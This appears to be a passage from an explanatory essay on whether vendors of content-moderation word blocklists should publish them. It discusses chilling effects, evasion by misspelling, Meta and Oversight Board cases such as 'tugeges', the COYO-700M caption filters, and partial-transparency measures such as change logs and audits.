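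Self-censorship is harder to measure, because unwritten messages leave no record. The nearest figures come from a 2021 Center for Democracy & Technology survey about monitoring in schools. Of the students surveyed, 58% said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew they might be monitored, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Although the survey covered monitoring rather than blocking, a student who has seen a search for "gay" blocked has similar reasons to be careful. Penalties also discourage speech. The Board thought that the Turkish outlets' fear of harsher sanctions had a chilling effect at a time when people especially needed independent news.

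Self-censorship also distorts the measurements. Suppose a group would normally write 1,000 harmless messages, 50 of which contain a listed word. The filter blocks those 50, a false positive rate of 5%. If the group learns to avoid the subject and leaves 40 of the 50 unwritten, the filter blocks only 10 of the remaining 960 messages, and the rate falls to about 1%. The list hasn't changed, and the same 50 messages still reach nobody, but an audit of sent messages would show a large improvement.

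## Should the lists be published?

Publishing a blocklist would let people see what is on it instead of guessing. But vendors worry about what abusers, competitors and journalists would do with it. These arguments don't apply equally to every entry, so a vendor could publish part of its list or show it only to some people.

### Would abusers adapt?

Discord and the search engines keep their lists private because someone who can read a list can evade it. On a live service, each blocked message may bring the sender closer to a suspension. With a copy of the list and its matching rule, an abuser could test thousands of ways to disguise a blocked word without that risk, then write a program to apply the ones that work. Secrecy also helps against coded insults, because the people who use them may not know that moderators have understood the code.

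Publishing the list would do little to help people get ordinary insults past a filter, because disguising a word is already easy. Song, Hong and colleagues, who studied 6.25 million exchanges with the commercial chatbot SimSimi, write in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* that many companies' filters are vulnerable to deliberate misspelling. In Shukla and colleagues' audit of Twitch, AutoMod missed 58% of attempts even with the type of disguise it recognised most often. At that rate, a person would need about 1.7 attempts on average (1 / 0.58) if attempts are independent, and reading the list could at best reduce that to one. The list might help more with the most notorious slurs, which AutoMod recognised in nearly every disguise.

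A vendor could also publish the normal spellings and keep its method of recognising disguised ones private. The public list *LDNOOBW V2* has a French version with common character substitutions reversed. That version has 2,380 entries instead of 4,056, so about two-fifths of the original French entries seem to be respellings of others. The same step shortens the English list by only 4%, although the compiler attributes its length to people's creativity in getting around filters.

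The argument that publishing the lists would help abusers evade them hardly applies to harmless words. Learning that a list contains "lesbian" or "breast" doesn't help an abuser, but it might help a deployer or a patient a lot.

### Cost, offence and embarrassment

Making a list carefully is expensive. Meta requires its regional teams to assess at least 50 posts for each proposed slur, and then has policy, public policy and communications staff review the result. At that rate, a list of 1,000 words would require assessing at least 50,000 posts. If rivals could copy the list for free, a vendor might spend less on checking it, and the people publication is meant to help would be worse off.

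This argument is reasonable for a list of regional slurs but weaker for a general profanity list like Amazon's, because a rival can already download nearly 13,000 English entries for free. Showing a list only to paying deployers, under a contract that forbids copying, would also protect most of its commercial value.

A published list of slurs can also offend its readers. When the Oversight Board asked for examples, Meta (2022) added a general paragraph with no example words to its hate speech policy and marked the request "Complete". It reasoned that people who want to know the rules may not want to see offensive language.

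That is a good reason to keep slurs off the main rules page, but a vendor could put them in a file that people open after a warning. It could also provide a search box that shows whether a word is listed. Other organisations already publish such material. The IFTAS catalogue includes a list of slurs from the social network Bluesky and a guide from Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, to offensive language on television and radio.

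Meta has since printed slurs itself, on a June 2026 page about five wrongful removals. The page includes one slur from each case, among them Greek and Turkish words for gay men, and explains why each use was acceptable. This is close to what the Board requested almost five years earlier, but far fewer people are likely to read a page about individual cases than the main rules.

The paragraph that Meta added in 2022 also gives users a reason to want the list. It allows people to condemn slurs or use them in an empowering way, but only if they "clearly indicate their intent". Someone who doesn't know that Meta regards a word as a slur has no reason to explain why they are using it.

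Vendors may also fear that critics will quote single entries out of context. People who learned that Copilot's list contained "Palestine" could easily have suspected a political motive, although "Israel" was on it too. A vendor could respond by publishing its reason for each entry, if it has kept a record, but Meta had no record of why it had listed "servant of the British". Criticism can also make a list worse, as when Google responded to The Markup by blocking more racial justice terms.

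### What outside readers can correct

The main argument for publication is that the people who use a word know best what it means. Meta listed "tugeges" in January 2024 after its research found people using the word to attack Kikuyus. Four months earlier, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state agency, had said it had no plans to ban the word as hate speech. A Kenyan who saw the entry could have told Meta this immediately. The word stayed on the list for about 18 months, until the Oversight Board told Meta what experts and members of the public had said about its other meanings.

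But local readers might not have agreed. In June 2024 the same commission warned Kenyans not to use the word about people with different political views, calling it hurtful and dehumanising, but did not add it to its hate speech lexicon. Publication would have given Meta better information, but Meta would still have had to make a decision.

Readers can also compare how a list treats different groups. Ramesh and colleagues checked whether each of twelve lists treated the words "gay", "lesbian" and "trans" alike, and did the same for one slur for each group. A list lost points if, for example, it contained the slur for lesbians but not the one for transgender people. Scores ranged from 56% to 100%, and Shutterstock's list scored 89%. The test is limited, because a list with none of the six words would also score 100%. An outsider could test six words on a hidden list by sending messages, but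 checking thousands would be much harder.

Early correction matters because a filter repeats its mistakes automatically. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon about police violence that Meta wrongly removed. Meta keeps banks of banned images and can automatically remove copies of them, and the Board warned that such banks can amplify the effect of a single bad decision. Similarly, a wrong entry on a word list affects every message that contains the word.

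But publishing a list can spread its mistakes, because others can easily copy it. Shutterstock's list was public, and Google still used it to filter C4.

Deployers could use a readable list to adapt the filter for their own users, but this takes work. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that AutoModerator saves moderators time but people still have to correct its mistakes. A large online community may have volunteers for this. A small shop with a chatbot probably won't read thousands of entries, so it would depend on other people to find the mistakes and on the vendor to fix them.

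Publishing the lists would help less with reclaimed slurs. All five posts that Meta restored in June 2026 contained words that can be serious insults. Readers of the list might well have agreed that those words belonged on it, and Meta would still have had to recognise the harmless uses.

### The COYO dispute

COYO-700M is a collection of 747 million images with captions, released in 2022 by Kakao Brain, a South Korean AI company. It shows that outsiders can find out a lot when a developer names its word lists, but that little may happen afterwards. *COYO-700M* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a fully automatic process that started with about 10 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. Among other filters, it removed captions containing words from three public lists.

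Because the lists were public, a GitHub user could read them and file a public report titled "Exclusion of marginalized groups during text filtering". The user pointed out that the first list contained "lesbian", "gay" and "queer", and that the second added the plurals. They warned that removing captions with these words would make the dataset less diverse, when image generators already had trouble depicting a diverse society.

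The user had not read the lists in full but found other odd entries. Two lists contained "god", and "menstruation" and "tampon" also appeared. Some ordinary words, such as "seaman", seemed to be there because people might use them as stand-ins for banned ones. That may make sense in a chat filter, where people try to avoid detection, but it makes much less sense for captions written by people who had no idea that anyone would filter them.

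Under the proposed remedy, Kakao Brain would check the lists, perhaps with the people affected, and draw up a set of words to allow. It would then restore the captions that no other filter had rejected and release a corrected version 1.1.

About two years later the issue was still open and had no comments, according to *GitHub / kakaobrain/coyo-dataset issues and pull requests*, a record from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. People had commented on 11 of the project's 15 issues, so the project did not ignore everyone. Ecosyste.ms' slightly later *GitHub / kakaobrain / coyo-dataset issue stats* gives an average of 2.44 comments per issue, although one technical problem with 16 comments raises that figure considerably.

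Kakao Brain's description of the dataset still names the same three lists and leaves the discussion of bias to a paper "to be released soon". It gives no count of the captions the lists removed, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Outside criticism led to a correction in another image dataset, LAION-5B. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child abuse images. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind it, released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed. LAION had much stronger reasons to act than Kakao Brain did, because such images are illegal and do severe harm, while leaving out harmless captions that contain the word "lesbian" carries no risk of prosecution.

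LAION's correction also depended on lists that are rightly secret. Child protection organisations gave LAION hashes, or short codes, of known images and links. Publishing the links would help people find the images, a danger that doesn't arise with a list of everyday words.

### Measures short of full publication

A vendor can give people much of the benefit of publication without printing its whole list.

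| Measure | What it reveals, and to whom | Main cost | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the matched word | One entry per block, to the deployer or user | Tells abusers which word to disguise | Amazon Bedrock, for deployers |
| Let deployers exempt words | Nothing by itself | Deployers have to choose the words | Discord |
| Publish neutral words for identity and health | Harmless entries, to everyone | Someone must decide which words are neutral | *LDNOOBW V2*, in part |
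| Keep a change log | What changed and when, to deployers or everyone | A detailed log gradually reveals the list | Public lists kept on GitHub |
| Report error rates by dialect and group | How often the filter is wrong, to everyone | Thousands of labelled texts per group | Dolma, for a classifier |
| Ask affected communities to review entries | Part or all of the list, to chosen groups | Time, and finding suitable reviewers | Meta |
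| Give auditors confidential access | The whole list, to a few people | The public must trust the auditors | Meta's Oversight Board |

Hiding the matched word does little to stop a determined abuser. If a 64-word message contains one listed word, the sender can find it in six attempts by testing half the message, then half of whichever part contains the word, and so on. Few ordinary users would think of doing this, so showing the matched word helps them much more than it helps abusers, except on services that punish every failed attempt.

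Amazon already returns the word to deployers, although AWS marks the field as optional in its European cloud documentation. A service could also warn people before they post. In the Kenyan case, the Oversight Board recommended giving users a chance to change a post that may break the hate speech rules. Meta's evidence on how well such warnings work was still tentative.

Vendors could let deployers exempt words without disclosing the lists. A support group for trans people could enter the words its members use without knowing which of them are on the list. Deployers on Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry can already switch off the whole profanity list, so letting them exempt single words would add little risk. This answers the usual objection, that some deployers would exempt slurs and let abuse through. If many deployers exempted the same word, the vendor would also have good evidence that the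 entry was a mistake.

A vendor could publish the neutral words on its list, such as identity and health terms, and withhold the slurs. It could also promise that certain words will never trigger a block on their own. Outsiders could check that promise by sending the filter harmless sentences containing each word.

*LDNOOBW V2* comes closest to separating neutral words from insults, because it keeps doubtful terms out of its main lists and in a separate file. Its compiler calls that file's categories "ad hoc" and asks native speakers to review the lists. Ramesh and colleagues recommend separating neutral words from insults, but they acknowledge that "gay" can be an insult in some contexts. If a vendor removes the single word "gay" from its blocklist, it will miss some of those insults unless another tool catches them.

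A public change log would be useful even if it didn't include the listed words. If AWS gave each version of its profanity list a number and a date, a clinic could run its leaflets through the filter again whenever the number changed. The log would cost almost nothing and reveal very little to abusers. If the vendor also kept a private log of the reason for each entry, its staff could check whether the reason still held. Public lists on GitHub already have a history of every edit, but it may not include the reasons.

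Error rates show how much harm a list does without revealing its entries. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to measure the effect of training-data filters on minorities. The notable exception they cite is Dolma, whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. A word list could be tested the same way.

A large vendor could manage the testing. Telling a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 harmless texts per group, or 23,000 for ten groups. Under its own rules, Meta would read that many posts to add 460 slurs. Choosing the texts fairly is harder, because a vendor could pick a collection on which its filter happens to do well. The results also would not show which entries to delete.

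**Community review.** In its *Multiple Case Decision* of April 2025, the Oversight Board asked Meta to consult affected groups whenever it audits its slur lists. The Board had explained why in its earlier case on reclaimed Arabic words, writing that Meta would be "unable to formulate nuanced lists" without regular advice from the targeted minorities in each country.

Meta agreed, but it promised to show outside groups the lists before they are final only if it proposes significant changes. That condition could leave out the entries most in need of review, because Meta's staff may not propose changing an old entry if they see nothing wrong with it. The timing is also uncertain. Meta publicly promises an annual audit, but it told the Board in the Kenyan case that the frequency depends on its resources.

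Reviewers also need time and, ideally, payment, and they won't always agree. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study rarely agreed on whether a slur had been reclaimed, so review will probably work better for finding neutral words and outdated meanings than for deciding how to treat reclaimed slurs. Stranisci and Hardmeier plan to involve anti-discrimination groups in testing filters for AI training data, which would extend this kind of review beyond social media.

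**Confidential auditors.** An auditor who can read the whole list can find entries that no outsider would think to test. The Oversight Board has had this access at Meta, but it cannot publish a list it sees. According to the Board's record of its recommendations, Meta also declined the Board's request for a public list of the people and organisations it designates as dangerous.

A cloud vendor could start with a smaller test. An auditor could supply several thousand neutral words for identity, health and everyday speech in minority dialects, and the vendor could report which are on its list. The auditor would not see any other entries. The test would depend on the vendor answering honestly, but the auditor could check a sample of the answers by sending texts to the product.

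Auditors also need permission to publish what they find. Kenyans know about the mistake with "tugeges" because the Board explained it in a public decision. If an auditor could report only to the vendor, the vendor might correct the list without telling the people whose messages it had wrongly blocked.
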